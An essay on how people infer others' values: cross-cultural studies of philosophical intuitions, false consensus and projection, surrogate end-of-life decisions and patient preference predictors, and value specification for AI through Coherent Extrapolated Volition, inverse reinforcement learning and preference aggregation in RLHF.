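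She might say that she has had more practice. Philosophers do have more practice at noticing the details of a case and ignoring irrelevant ones, but it is harder to show that their verdicts are more often correct, because nobody has a list of the right answers. She might also find that the stranger had imagined a different case, perhaps one in which the truth would come out and cause a worse riot. Then they haven't really disagreed, and a clearer description should lead them to the same verdict.

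A third possibility is that each verdict is true for the group that makes it. That brings premise 2 back, because a verdict that holds only for a group depends on what its members think. Weinberg and colleagues considered this answer for the rules of good reasoning and thought it preposterous that the right rules for rich people should differ from those for poor people.

### What happened when researchers asked

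Weinberg and colleagues were among the first to test whether other people share philosophers' intuitions. They gave students at Rutgers University a story about Bob, whose friend Jill has driven a Buick for years. Bob therefore thinks she drives an American car. He doesn't know that someone has stolen the Buick, or that she has replaced it with a Pontiac, which is also American. The students had to say whether Bob really knows that her car is American or only believes it.

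Stories like this are called Gettier cases, after Edmund Gettier, who used two of them in 1963 to argue that a justified true belief isn't always knowledge. Nearly all philosophers had thought it obvious that Bob only believes it. Of 66 students of European ancestry, 17 (26 per cent) said that he knows it, compared with a majority of the East Asian students (13 of 23) and of the students with family origins in India, Pakistan or Bangladesh (14 of 23). Weinberg and colleagues concluded that the best reply to a professor who appeals to "our" intuitions is to ask who "we" are.

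In 2004, Edouard Machery, Ron Mallon, Shaun Nichols and Stich found a similar difference over names. They adapted a case by Saul Kripke in which a man has heard only that Gödel proved a famous theorem, but someone called Schmidt actually proved it. Kripke thought the man was clearly still talking about Gödel when he used the name. American students gave this answer a little more than half the time, and students in Hong Kong about a third of the time.

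Researchers found the difference over names again in several later studies, but those who repeated the Gettier test did not find the difference that Weinberg and colleagues had reported. Minsun Kim and Yuan Yuan did not find it with the story about Jill's car, and Hamid Seyedsayamdost did not reproduce the differences on three other stories. Machery led a study that gave two Gettier cases to people in four cultures, and people in all four tended to deny that the character had knowledge. Weinberg and colleagues' result was fragile because each of the smaller groups had only 23 people.

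*Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Robust Across Demographic Differences* (Knobe, 2019) drew a much broader conclusion from results like these, citing 30 studies in which patterns first found in one group turned up in others. Some of the patterns are so odd that few people would have expected other groups to share them. Joshua Knobe is best known for discovering that people are more inclined to call a side effect intentional if it is harmful than if it is helpful, even when the person who caused it didn't care either way. In a study by Alan Leslie and colleagues, children heard about a boy called Andy who brings home a frog, knowing that this will upset his friend Janine in one version of the story and please her in the other. Andy doesn't care either way. Four-year-olds already tended to say that he upset her on purpose but did not please her on purpose. Most three-year-olds couldn't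 follow the story and insisted that Andy did care.

Stich and Machery (2021), in *Demographic Differences in Philosophical Intuition*, accused Knobe of cherry-picking. They listed 100 studies that had found differences in philosophical intuitions between groups, including ten on the effect Knobe himself had discovered. They accepted that several early findings had failed to replicate, but pointed out that these all came from two papers, which had attracted attention by challenging how philosophers work. As far as they knew, nobody had tried to replicate the cross-cultural and developmental studies that Knobe cited.

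They were right that Knobe's list was incomplete, but their own list can't settle the matter either. They compiled it by looking for studies that reported differences and left out any that had failed to replicate, so it doesn't show how often researchers look for a difference and find none. It also doesn't give the size of the differences, which matters because the Moral Machine experiment accounts for nearly all of the 40 million participants, and in a sample that large even a trivial difference will be statistically reliable.

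Knobe replied in *Difference and Robustness in the Patterns of Philosophical Intuition Across Demographic Groups* that he had never denied that groups differ. He had claimed that the same patterns appear despite the differences. For example, people tend to say that a man whose character changes after a brain injury is still the same person if he has become morally better, but not if he has become worse. Researchers tested this in six cultures and found a reliable effect in five and a weaker one in the same direction in the sixth. Two countries can both show this pattern even if people in one are much more likely overall to say that he is still the same person.

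### Stable averages and divided people

The argument between Knobe and his critics only partly helps someone who wants to know whether others share their intuition, because both sides compare groups. Knobe (2021), in *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Stable Across Both Demographic Groups and Situations*, reanalysed a large study in which people from many countries read about a universe where earlier events completely determine everything. When asked whether anyone there could have free will, 47 per cent said yes and 53 per cent said no, and the split did not differ reliably between regions.

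The striking similarity is in how much people disagree. Two random people would agree only about half the time, wherever they came from. A philosopher who feels sure that such people could not be free can infer almost nothing from that feeling about what a stranger thinks. As Knobe says, about half of the participants must be wrong, whichever answer is right.

Wesley Buckwalter and Stich once suggested that men and women have different intuitions about the magistrate case and several others. Toni Adleberg and colleagues later tested this suggestion and did not find the differences. Their result is reassuring for anyone worried that men had built their own intuitions into moral theory, but it doesn't show whether nearly everyone condemns the magistrate or whether both sexes are equally divided about him.

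Philosophers may be the group whose intuitions stand out most. Christina Starmans and Ori Friedman gave a Gettier case to 950 professors at 11 North American universities, 75 of them philosophers, and to 224 people without advanced degrees. The philosophers' judgements differed dramatically from everyone else's, including other professors'. Starmans and Friedman suggested that studying philosophy might create an "echo chamber of intuitions", though philosophers could reply that they understand knowledge better because they have studied it.

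That reply is less convincing when philosophers have made a claim about how ordinary people talk. Many philosophers held that people are less willing to say that someone knows something when a mistake would have serious consequences, and they worked hard to explain why. In 2019, David Rose and colleagues tested this with 3,530 people in 19 countries and found virtually no such effect. Knobe counts the result as evidence that people everywhere are alike, while Stich and Machery count it as evidence that philosophers differ from other people. Both are right, and these philosophers could have found out much sooner by asking people outside philosophy.

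A philosopher's own intuitions can still be useful to her, because some arguments need only one person's intuitions. On The Experimental Philosophy Blog, Knobe describes having three intuitions about two people who behave identically, although only one happens to cause harm. He feels that the person who caused harm deserves a lot of blame, that the other deserves little, and that a difference in outcome alone can't affect how much blame anyone deserves. These intuitions can't all be true, so he has to give one up, even if nobody else has ever shared them.

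### Projecting moral views

Ordinary people also move from "I judge" to "we judge". Psychologists have found the false consensus effect for moral opinions as well as for choices such as whether to wear a sandwich board. The effect isn't limited to Western individualists. Matsuo and colleagues reported in 2023 that people in Japan project their moral views onto others. *Cross-Cultural Examination of the False Consensus Effect* reports that the effect appeared among both Koreans and European Americans in choices about everyday preferences and imaginary conflicts, and tended to be stronger among the Koreans.

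Chuo University (2026), writing about deviant behaviour, warns that people inclined to feel sympathy may wrongly assume that many others feel it too. It suggests that explaining such misperceptions might sometimes prevent bad behaviour better than another list of prohibitions. This is worth trying, but Krueger and Clement found that warning people about projection did very little to reduce it.

Overestimating agreement may affect how people treat those who disagree. In studies published in 2012, Geoffrey Goodwin and John Darley found that people were more likely to regard a moral belief as objectively true, rather than a matter of opinion, when they thought more people shared it. Changing how much agreement participants perceived also changed how objective they thought the belief was. People who thought a belief was objective were less open to someone who rejected it and thought worse of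 that person's character.

If we combine this with projection, a person might start with a moral opinion, assume most people share it, take that agreement as a sign that the opinion is objectively true, and conclude that anyone who disagrees must be ignorant or bad. There is some evidence for each step, but these studies didn't follow the same people through all of them. Belief in objective truth may also lead people to assume agreement, since someone who already thinks a moral claim is plainly true will expect others to have noticed. The link Steiner and colleagues found between overestimating agreement and populist attitudes is consistent with this sequence, but also with several other explanations.

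### Denying shared values to other people

People also make the opposite mistake about their opponents. In a 2024 paper reporting eight studies, Curtis Puryear and colleagues found that Democrats and Republicans both overestimated how many people in the other party approved of blatant wrongs such as embezzlement and child pornography. Almost everyone in both parties condemns these things, so participants would have been far more accurate had they assumed that their opponents felt as they did.

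Some of the overestimate may be unavoidable, because when only one person in a hundred approves of something, careless guesses can be far too high but hardly too low. But the belief also seems to influence how people treat each other. Participants who learned that a single opponent condemned such wrongs became more willing to work with opponents and dehumanized them less. One opponent is a tiny sample, but was a good guide to the rest because this value is so widely shared.

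Recent experiments have found that people are also too pessimistic about strangers' honesty, overestimating how many would lie or cheat. In an earlier study, published in 2019, Alain Cohn and colleagues handed in more than 17,000 supposedly lost wallets at banks, hotels and other public places in 40 countries. In 38 of them, staff were more likely to contact the owner if the wallet contained money. Americans who tried to predict the results expected more money to mean fewer returns.

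People can both project their values onto others and deny that others share them, partly because they do these things to different groups. In 2005, Joachim Krueger and Jordan Robbins reviewed the research and found that people project much more strongly onto groups they belong to than onto groups they don't. Someone estimating what her own party thinks can consult her own views, but when she estimates what the other party thinks, she is more likely to rely on what she has heard about it, much of it from people who dislike it. But in a study by Tamura (2011), men and women who estimated how many people shared their opinions projected onto the opposite sex as well as their own.

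The two errors can also occur in the same estimate. Suppose 20 per cent of people would keep the money from a lost wallet. Those who would keep it guess that 60 per cent of people would, and those who would return it guess 40 per cent. This is a false consensus effect of 20 points, yet both groups underestimate how honest people are. The honest majority, like the Princeton students with doubts about drinking, would guess more accurately if they assumed that more people were like them.

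Projection can even cause people to deny that others share their values. Imagine a man who supports longer prison sentences because he cares about the victims of crime. He assumes that anyone who cares about victims will support longer sentences too, so when his neighbour opposes them, he concludes that she doesn't care about victims. In fact she cares about them as much as he does, but thinks that long sentences produce more crime. He missed a value they share because he expected her to reason as he does.

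He could avoid this by asking her why she opposes the policy. He would still be relying on his own case as Hobbes allowed, assuming that she feels concern for other people as he does, but not that her concern leads her to want the same things.

### What moral psychologists can do differently

Moral psychologists rarely rely on introspection alone, but they often choose to ask about stories that produce a strong reaction in themselves. Three habits would make this less risky.

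One remedy is to sample more widely within countries as well as between them. Jonathan Haidt, Silvia Koller and Maria Dias (1993) interviewed people in Philadelphia and two Brazilian cities about offensive acts that harmed nobody, such as a man having sex with a dead chicken before cooking it. Poorer and less educated people tended to think he had done something seriously wrong, and richer and better educated people tended not to. For most of the stories, social classes differed more than Brazil and the United States did. A researcher who had compared only students from the two countries could have missed most of the disagreement. Researchers should also report the spread of answers along with the average.

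Researchers can also vary the wording of a question. Shaun Nichols and Knobe described a universe in which everything is completely determined, and asked some people whether anybody there could be fully morally responsible for their actions. Most said no. They told others that a man in that universe, Bill, had killed his wife and children, and asked whether he was fully morally responsible. Most said yes. Someone who had asked himself only one of these questions might have felt sure he knew what people think about responsibility. Researchers also need to ask participants how they understood the story. Most people interviewed about Julie and Mark, for example, did not believe that no harm would follow, although the story had been written to rule out harm.

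Finally, researchers can treat their own reaction as a hypothesis and write it down before they collect any data. Knobe expected Americans, but not people in other cultures, to be drawn to the view that nobody in a fully determined universe could be responsible. When he and his colleagues tested this in 2010, people in the other cultures were drawn to it too. He says he would also have wrongly predicted a large effect in every experiment on stability that his 2021 paper reviews, and that he still can't explain the results. Knobe has spent his career studying other people's intuitions and is still often surprised by them, so a philosopher who has consulted only her own should probably ask a few other people about the magistrate before writing about what "we" think.

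## Judging what another person would want

Sometimes we need to know what one particular person values. A survey is less helpful here, because that person may be in the minority, but we often know things about them that no survey covers.

### The golden rule and Shaw's objection

The golden rule tells people to treat others as they would like others to treat them. *Golden Rule introduction* points out that people who quote the rule tend to assume it has a single, clear sense. George Bernard Shaw attacked the most literal sense in *Maxims for Revolutionists* (1903), telling readers not to follow the rule because other people's "tastes may not be the same". The manager was following the rule in this sense when she offered her staff the holiday she would have liked.

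The usual reply is to apply the rule at a higher level. The manager would want her own boss to find out what she enjoys, not reward her with whatever he enjoys, so the rule requires her to find out what her staff enjoy. Marshall McLuhan and Barrington Nevitt wrote in 1973, in a passage quoted in Kuhns's *A dictionary of Marshall McLuhan's quotations*, that the golden rule had fallen out of use and that people were now supposed to do to others what those others wanted, but on this reading the old rule already required that.

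This reply answers Shaw and also makes it safer to generalize from introspection. The manager now generalizes from her wish that others take her tastes into account, which is probably much more common than her taste for holidays. That wish still isn't universal, since some patients would rather leave a hard decision to a daughter or a doctor than have anyone work out what they would have chosen.

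But the manager can't use the higher-level rule to find out what her staff enjoy, or to decide which of a person's wishes to follow when they conflict. If a friend who begged you last week never to give him a cigarette now asks you for one, you can't treat him by his own values until you have decided which request expresses them.

### Substituted judgement

Doctors have to judge what a patient would want when she can't speak for herself. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (2025) notes that most people leave no written instructions, and that the instructions others leave often don't cover what happens. Doctors then usually turn to a surrogate, often a spouse or child.

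In many countries, the surrogate is supposed to use substituted judgement, which means making the decision the patient would have made if she were able to. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (2026) divides this into a factual question, what the patient would have decided, and a moral claim, that the surrogate should decide the same way. The main alternative is to choose what is best for the patient's overall well-being. Substituted judgement is in effect the golden rule at the higher level. A surrogate who asks only "What would I want?" is using the version that Shaw attacked.

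The patient's values matter most when there is no clear medical answer. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026) points out that there is often no single best treatment, and that the choice depends on how the patient would weigh the risks and benefits. The surrogate therefore has to know how the patient ranks, for example, a longer life against a more comfortable one, and rankings are the hardest part of someone's values to infer from one's own.

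### How often surrogates are right

Researchers can't ask an unconscious patient what she wants, so they describe imaginary situations to people who can still answer, ask what they would want, and separately ask their surrogates to predict the answers. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) reviewed 16 studies of this kind. In one scenario, the patient imagines that she has been in a coma for months after a stroke, breathes with a machine and is unlikely to wake up. She then says whether she would want doctors to try to revive her if her heart stopped.

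The same three researchers repeated the main figures in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007). The studies covered 151 scenarios and 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, and the surrogates were right about 68 per cent of the time. Surrogates the patients had picked did no better than the relatives the law would have appointed. Several studies found that doctors did worse than surrogates.

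A figure like 68 per cent is hard to judge without knowing how much the patients agreed with one another. In another paper called *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 pairs of patients and surrogates answered questions about treatment for a stroke. Surrogates were right 96 per cent of the time about whether the patient would want a clot-dissolving drug rather than no treatment. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so always guessing yes would have been right 97.5 per cent of the time. The surrogates identified only one of the five patients who would have refused it. Patients were more divided about joining a certain kind of clinical trial, and surrogates predicted their answers no better than chance.

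No surrogate could be right every time, because many people change their answers when researchers give them the same scenarios again later. Some of the surrogates' errors may therefore come from patients who had no settled preference.

### Errors that follow the surrogate's own wishes

Fagerlin and colleagues (2001), in *Projection in surrogate decisions about life-sustaining medical treatments*, tested whether surrogates' own wishes influence their predictions of what a patient would want. In one study, 60 students made predictions for a parent. In the other, 361 elderly outpatients each chose a surrogate, who made predictions for them. The surrogates also said what they would want for themselves. Their predictions were closer to their own wishes than to the patients', and most of their errors came from wrongly assuming that the patient shared their wishes.

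Marks and Arkes (2008) used data from seriously ill patients and their surrogates. Among pairs who wanted different things, 62.5 per cent of surrogates projected their own view onto the patient about resuscitation, and 88.4 per cent did so about whether to extend life or relieve pain. Moorman and Carr (2007) reported the same tendency in 2,750 married couples, who were wrong about each other's wishes 13 per cent of the time in one kind of scenario and 26 per cent in another.

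Despite these results, surrogates may still benefit from consulting their own wishes. Fagerlin and colleagues also found that surrogates who projected were right more often than those who predicted the opposite of what they wanted themselves. Suppose a man wants the same treatment as his wife in 70 per cent of scenarios. If he always predicts that she wants what he wants, he will be right 70 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the average surrogate, although all his errors will be projections. To do better, he needs to know in which scenarios she differs from him. If he corrects for projection without knowing this, he may introduce as many errors as he removes.

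Even a surrogate who predicts the patient's choice correctly may not follow it. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard*, asked 153 people in relationships to make hypothetical end-of-life decisions for themselves and for their partner, and to predict what their partner would decide. Participants expected their partner to choose much as they would, but they were more willing to accept a life-saving treatment that might reduce quality of life when deciding for their partner. Perhaps they found it harder to let a partner die than to imagine dying themselves.

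### Imagining against asking

A natural remedy is to try harder to see things from the other person's point of view. In *Perspective Mistaking* (2018), Eyal, Steffel and Epley described this method to 336 people, and about two thirds expected it to make judgements more accurate. The researchers then tested it in 25 experiments.

In the first fifteen experiments, people judged strangers' emotions from their faces or posture, or tried to spot fake smiles and lies. Participants told to take the stranger's perspective were on average slightly less accurate than those given no special instructions. In the next nine, people mostly predicted what a partner or a stranger would think of things such as films, jokes, art and opinions. Taking the other person's perspective did not help here either, and it slightly reduced accuracy on one of the three measures. It seemed to make people rely a little less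 on their own views, but what they relied on instead was no more accurate.

The last experiment compared imagining with asking. In each of 104 couples, one partner predicted, on a seven-point scale, how much the other would agree with 20 statements, such as "I would like to spend a year in London or Paris". Some first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were living it. Others spent the five minutes asking their partner about all or half of the statements.

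| What the predictor did first | Exactly right, out of 20 | Thought they got exactly right |
|---|---|---|
| Used any strategy they liked | 4.9 | 12.6 |
| Imagined the partner's day | 4.0 | 13.5 |
| Asked about the odd-numbered statements | 6.4 | 13.5 |
| Asked about the even-numbered statements | 7.4 | 14.5 |
| Asked about all the statements | 8.6 | 14.8 |

Even those who asked about everything were exactly right less than half the time, because they had to turn a spoken answer into a number. But their average error was 0.9 points on the scale, compared with 1.5 for those who used any strategy they liked and 1.7 for those who imagined. People who asked about half the statements improved only on that half. People's confidence was almost unrelated to their accuracy, so a wife's certainty that she knows her husband's mind is weak evidence that she does.

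Yet discussing treatment in advance does not seem to help surrogates. The 2006 review found no improvement, and according to *I Wish I Knew* (2025), such discussions seem only to make surrogates less likely to say that they don't know what the patient wants. This is probably because families discuss the wrong questions. The couples in the experiment, by contrast, asked about the exact statements on the test a few minutes beforehand. A mother who tells her children that she doesn't want "a lot of fuss at the end" has given them little help in deciding whether to treat her pneumonia if she has severe dementia.

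### Predicting from similar patients

When nobody can ask the patient, it is still possible to find out what other people want. In their 2007 paper, Shalowitz and colleagues tried a very simple rule based on surveys of Americans. It predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1 per cent chance that she will be able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and otherwise that she doesn't. The rule was right in 78.5 per cent of cases, and surrogates were right in 78.4 per cent of the same cases. (These scenarios were probably easier than the rest, which would explain why the surrogates did better than 68 per cent.)

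A rule that used no information about the individual patients therefore did as well as surrogates who had often known them for decades. The test slightly favored the rule, since many scenarios called recovery "unlikely" without giving a figure, and the researchers had to decide how the rule should treat such wording. But a rule that took account of differences between patients might do better than the surrogates.

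Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a better method in 2014, the patient preference predictor. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (2026) describes how it would work. Researchers would survey many people about their circumstances, attitudes and experiences, and about the treatment they would want in various situations. A statistical model would then estimate what a particular patient would want from characteristics such as age, gender, education and religion.

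It is uncertain how much knowing a patient's sex, education or religion would improve an estimate of what they want. Hanel and colleagues found that the values of men and women, and of people with different levels of education, overlap almost completely. If the same is true of medical preferences, knowing that a patient is a well-educated woman will hardly change the estimate. Religion may be more useful, since some religious and cultural groups have different preferences about end-of-life treatment.

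A common objection to the predictor is that it threatens the patient's autonomy. According to *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (2026), decisions about a patient's treatment should reflect her own values, not broad correlations with race, age or social class. Suppose two surrogates both correctly refuse a ventilator for the same widow. One knows that she watched her husband die on a ventilator and hated it, and the other has looked up what widows of seventy usually choose. If autonomy only requires that she gets the treatment she would have chosen, both have respected it. The objection depends on a stronger view, that respecting her means deciding on the basis of her own reasons. That view has some appeal, but it also counts against a surrogate who assumes she wants what he would want, because his wishes are not her reasons either. The objection is weakest when nobody knows anything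 about what the patient wanted.

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, proposed a version that would use evidence about the patient herself. They would train a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, on text such as her social media posts, and ask it what she would choose. This partly answers the objection. But people choose what to post, usually for an audience, and few post about whether they would want a ventilator. A model might reproduce her opinions on films well but have little evidence about which treatment she would want.

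Evidence could settle much of this, but very little exists. Wendler told Stacey Kusterbeck, a medical journalist, that we don't know whether an AI version will work, "because no one has built one and tested it out". A good test would compare its predictions, and those of surrogates and the simple survey rule, with patients' own answers.

Surrogates seem willing to use a predictor as long as they still make the decision. In interviews for *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported the idea, but a major theme was that surrogates should control how treatment decisions are made. Some worried that hospitals might use predictors to deny patients expensive care. The other five said they would not use one because they had based their decisions on the patient's best interests rather than on what the patient would have chosen.

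### Anna's mother

Suppose a stroke leaves Anna's mother in a coma with no chance of recovery, and Anna has to decide whether her mother would want doctors to keep her alive. Anna has three pieces of evidence. In one American survey, 75 per cent of 1,311 adults said they would not want to be kept alive in that condition. Anna herself would want to be kept alive. And after visiting a friend in the same condition, her mother once said, "Never let them do that to me."

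Based on the survey, the probability that Anna's mother would refuse is 75 per cent, or odds of 3 to 1. Since Anna already has the survey, her own wish is further evidence only if she is more like her mother than a stranger is. Identical twins' answers to political questions correlate at about 0.5, so 0.2 seems a reasonable guess for a mother and daughter. With that correlation, Anna's wish to be kept alive lowers the probability that her mother would refuse to 60 per cent, which halves the odds to 1.5 to 1.

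If a woman who would refuse is eight times as likely to make such a remark as one who would accept, the remark multiplies the odds of refusal by eight.

| Evidence so far | Odds that she would refuse | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The survey | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| The survey and Anna's own wish | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| The survey, Anna's own wish and the remark | 12 to 1 | 92% |

The remark should count most, then the survey, then Anna's own wish. If she chose what she would want for herself, she would have an 8 per cent chance of doing what her mother wanted.

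The factor of eight is a guess, and the right figure depends on how closely the remark fits the situation. If her mother had said only that she didn't want to be a burden, a woman who would refuse might be just twice as likely to say it as one who wouldn't. The final probability would then be 75 per cent, and the survey would count most. The survey would count for less if the doctors thought her mother might recover, because its question was about a coma with no chance of recovery.

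Anna's brother Paul would not want doctors to keep him alive. If he reasons in the same way from the survey, the remark and his own wish, he should conclude that there is a 97 per cent probability that their mother would refuse. Anna and Paul should therefore nearly agree about their mother, even though they want opposite things for themselves. If they argue, comparing what each of them has heard her say would help more than explaining what they would want in her place.

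## Specifying values for machines, and judging the values of machines

Anna and Paul had to work out what a woman they had known all their lives would want, whereas people who build AI systems have to decide what a system should do for millions of strangers. They face the problem of value specification, which is stating or learning what someone values precisely enough for another agent to act on it. A designer can't interview everyone, so she may start from what she would want herself. Many proposals for specifying values are meant to avoid this.

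Once a system is running, people also use what they know about human minds to infer the machine's own goals. This second inference needs different evidence from the first, which is about what people value and is made by designers who are people themselves.

### Asking an improved humanity

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) argued against giving a powerful AI a short list of moral principles. He expected any such list to leave out things people care about, so an AI told to protect people from harm might do it by taking away their liberty. He also thought programmers were "ordinary shmucks" who deserved no larger vote than anyone else.

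Yudkowsky began with a man called Fred, who asks for box A because he believes it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so handing Fred box A gives him what he asked for but not what he wanted. Yudkowsky used "volition" for what Fred would choose if he knew where the diamond was. He then extended the idea to what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, had grown up further together and were more like the people they wish they were. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred is never a reason to kill and hopes to outgrow it. An older Fred would be horrified by the killing, so it is not part of his volition.

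The AI would predict the volitions of all of humanity and act where they agree. This is substituted judgement for a whole species, except that the surrogate goes by what an improved version of the patient would want. Yudkowsky meant preferences to be weighed by strength and clarity as well as number, so a weak, confused preference of 60 per cent of people might lose to a strong, clear preference of 10 per cent. The AI would also need more agreement to bring something about than to prevent it. If people's volitions were too scattered to predict, it should stop or call a programmer instead of guessing.

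A reader asked Yudkowsky whether his moral philosophy told him to want whatever everyone else wants. He said it didn't, and that he was only trying not to be a jerk. His reason for including everyone was closer to the golden rule. He imagined al-Qaeda programmers who were building such an AI and honestly feared making a terrible mistake. Telling them to adopt his values would be pointless, so he would advise them to distrust their present opinions and consult all of humanity. He thought they would give him the same advice, and that he should take it.

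### If people would not agree

The proposal depends on people's wishes converging, and some disagreements probably would disappear with more knowledge. The man who wants longer prison sentences and the neighbour who opposes them both care about victims, so they might agree once they knew what long sentences do to crime. But Alexander and his housemate could learn everything about each other and still want different things from the same house. They might settle on a rule for sharing it without agreeing that quiet matters more than a clean dresser. Yudkowsky's later argument for the psychological unity of humankind doesn't solve this problem, because people with the same emotions can rank things differently.

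Yudkowsky himself raised the worse possibility that only 20 per cent of people care about being kind, and that history seems full of kindness because people like to pass on such stories. The other 80 per cent might then agree to shut the 20 per cent out of later decisions, or to let anyone with a computer create conscious beings and torture them. He thought it unlikely that most people lack the wish to be better, because the wish looked universal to him, but he called this intuition worthless as evidence. He was right to distrust it, because someone who looks for this wish will find it first in himself and then in people whose words others thought worth preserving, and neither is a fair sample.

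He saw no way to rule out the bad outcome without putting the programmers' values in charge. When a reader objected that some rights should hold whatever the majority thinks, he replied that the AI could learn about such rights only from people, and that if he wrote down ten himself, he would get at least three wrong. As a safeguard, he considered appointing a "Last Judge" who would look at the predicted outcome and either approve it or switch the AI off. But the judge would have to decide by somebody's values, most likely the judge's own, so one person's values would matter a great deal at the last step.

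The programmers also have to choose whose volitions to start from and how to extrapolate them, and Yudkowsky accepted that different choices could lead to different results. A designer following his proposal would still rely on her own values, though less. The proposal also describes a goal without a method for reaching it, and he warned that he might scrap it within a year. Researchers who wanted something they could build have mostly tried to learn values from what people do.

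### Values and mistakes in the same behaviour

In inverse reinforcement learning, a program infers what someone wants from how they act. This would be fairly easy if people always chose what was best for them. Because they don't, the program also has to work out how they turn their wants into actions, including any bad habits and errors of reasoning. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that behaviour alone isn't enough to separate the two.

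Suppose one of the manager's employees ends every year with ten days of unused holiday. The program could explain her behaviour in at least four ways.

| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| More rest than she gets | Imperfectly, because she keeps putting off the booking |
| Exactly what she does, including the unused holiday | Perfectly |
| Nothing | By fixed routine |
| The opposite of everything she does | By always picking the worst option |

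All four explanations fit everything she does. Watching her for longer wouldn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assumed that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation. The mistake could also be serious, because whatever the program does on her behalf, some set of wants that fits her behaviour would make the resulting loss at least half the worst possible loss.

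Scientists often deal with this sort of problem by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation, and found that it favours the wrong ones. The last three explanations need little more than a description of what she does. The first also has to specify how badly she procrastinates, and over what. And anyone can reverse both what she wants and how she chooses with hardly any extra code, so a rule that prefers simple explanations can't tell a wish for rest from a wish to avoid it. (Part of this argument is informal. It assumes a reasonable programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann gave reasons rather than a proof that the sensible explanation is complicated.)

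Yet people judge one another's wants and mistakes every day, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that people must share some assumptions, not learned from observation, about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They called these normative assumptions.

A modeller can obviously look for them in her own case. If she has wanted a holiday, failed to book it and regretted it, the first explanation will come to mind at once. She will dismiss the fourth because she has never been like that, and she will probably be right, since no human being seems to work that way. Her own case is a much worse guide to whether this employee is a procrastinator or just likes her job, because she will tend to see whichever is true of herself. Armstrong and Mindermann pointed out that people from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, and that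 even a person's account of their own values can change with the order of the questions. An explanation of the employee's behaviour is therefore partly evidence about the person who proposed it.

The modeller could sensibly ask the employee, but a program that learns from her answer needs another assumption, that people usually want what they say they want. This assumption is safer for some reports than for others. It is less safe here because choosing between time and money means ranking them, and people often report their rankings inaccurately.

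### One score for many people

Developers of chatbots rely heavily on a particular kind of question. They show a person, called a rater, two responses to the same request and ask which is better. They then fit a model that gives every response a single score, so that a larger gap between two scores means a higher chance that a rater will prefer the response with the higher one. If u(A) and u(B) are the scores, the chance that a rater prefers A is:

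e^u(A) / (e^u(A) + e^u(B))

If one response scores one point higher than another, about 73 per cent of comparisons should favour it. The developers then train the chatbot to produce responses with high scores. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

The formula treats disagreement as noise around one shared set of values. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what happens when raters really do want different things. With unlimited data, and raters who compare every pair equally often, the scores put the responses in the same order as a voting rule called the Borda count. Under this rule, each option earns the share of votes it gets against each of the others, and the option with the highest total wins. (Siththaranjan and colleagues used the average instead of the total, which gives the same order.)

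Suppose 55 per cent of raters rank response A over B and B over C, while 45 per cent rank B over C and C over A.

| Response | Share against A | Share against B | Share against C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.10 |
| B | 0.45 | – | 1.00 | 1.45 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.00 | – | 0.45 |

B wins, although most raters prefer A to both alternatives. This may well be a good result, since 45 per cent of people rank A last and nobody ranks B last. But a designer who prefers A, and knows that most people agree with her, could be puzzled when the chatbot keeps producing B.

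The result also depends on C, which nobody puts first. If the developers had offered only A and B, A would have won by 55 to 45. The raters in the majority could also make A win if they all falsely claimed to prefer C to B, which would change the totals to 1.10 for A, 0.90 for B and 1.00 for C. Siththaranjan and colleagues noted that raters may have this incentive to misreport their preferences.

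Comparisons also leave out how much people care. In an example from the same paper, a company builds a chatbot to help students apply to college. Most of its customers come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is American aid for students with low incomes. Suppose 80 per cent of students lose one unit of benefit from reading about the grant, and 20 per cent gain ten. Mentioning it would benefit students by 1.2 units on average, but four comparisons in five would favour leaving it out. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, however many there are.

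In a case like this, a designer who could afford college only because of such a grant might notice what the comparisons had missed. Her experience wouldn't show how many students need the grant, but it would give her a reason to find out.

Siththaranjan and colleagues suggested fitting a range of scores for each response instead of a single score, so that a wide range would reveal disagreement. They tested this on data that mixed judgements of how helpful a response was with judgements of how harmless it was. Their method detected that some information was missing, even without labels showing which kind each judgement was. In one version, the responses explained 53 per cent of the variation in scores for the mixed data, compared with 89 and 77 per cent when the two kinds were kept apart. Finding a disagreement is useful, but developers still have to decide whose preference to follow.

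### Who chooses, and from what

Raters can choose only among the responses developers show them. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, tested how much this matters. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people, representative of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests to a chatbot, such as for travel advice or help with writing, and picked the best of four responses to each. Zhang and colleagues had chosen three of the responses to express different values, and the fourth was an ordinary response from a language model.

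The researchers mainly looked at two dimensions of values. One runs from religion and tradition to secular reasoning, and the other from economic and physical security to personal autonomy. In every country, most people scored near the middle, but many leaned clearly towards each of the four combinations. The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 language models. In English, nearly all the models' responses leaned towards secular reasoning and autonomy, and only 41 per cent of people's scores fell within the range the models covered. In Hindi, some models moved towards tradition and security.

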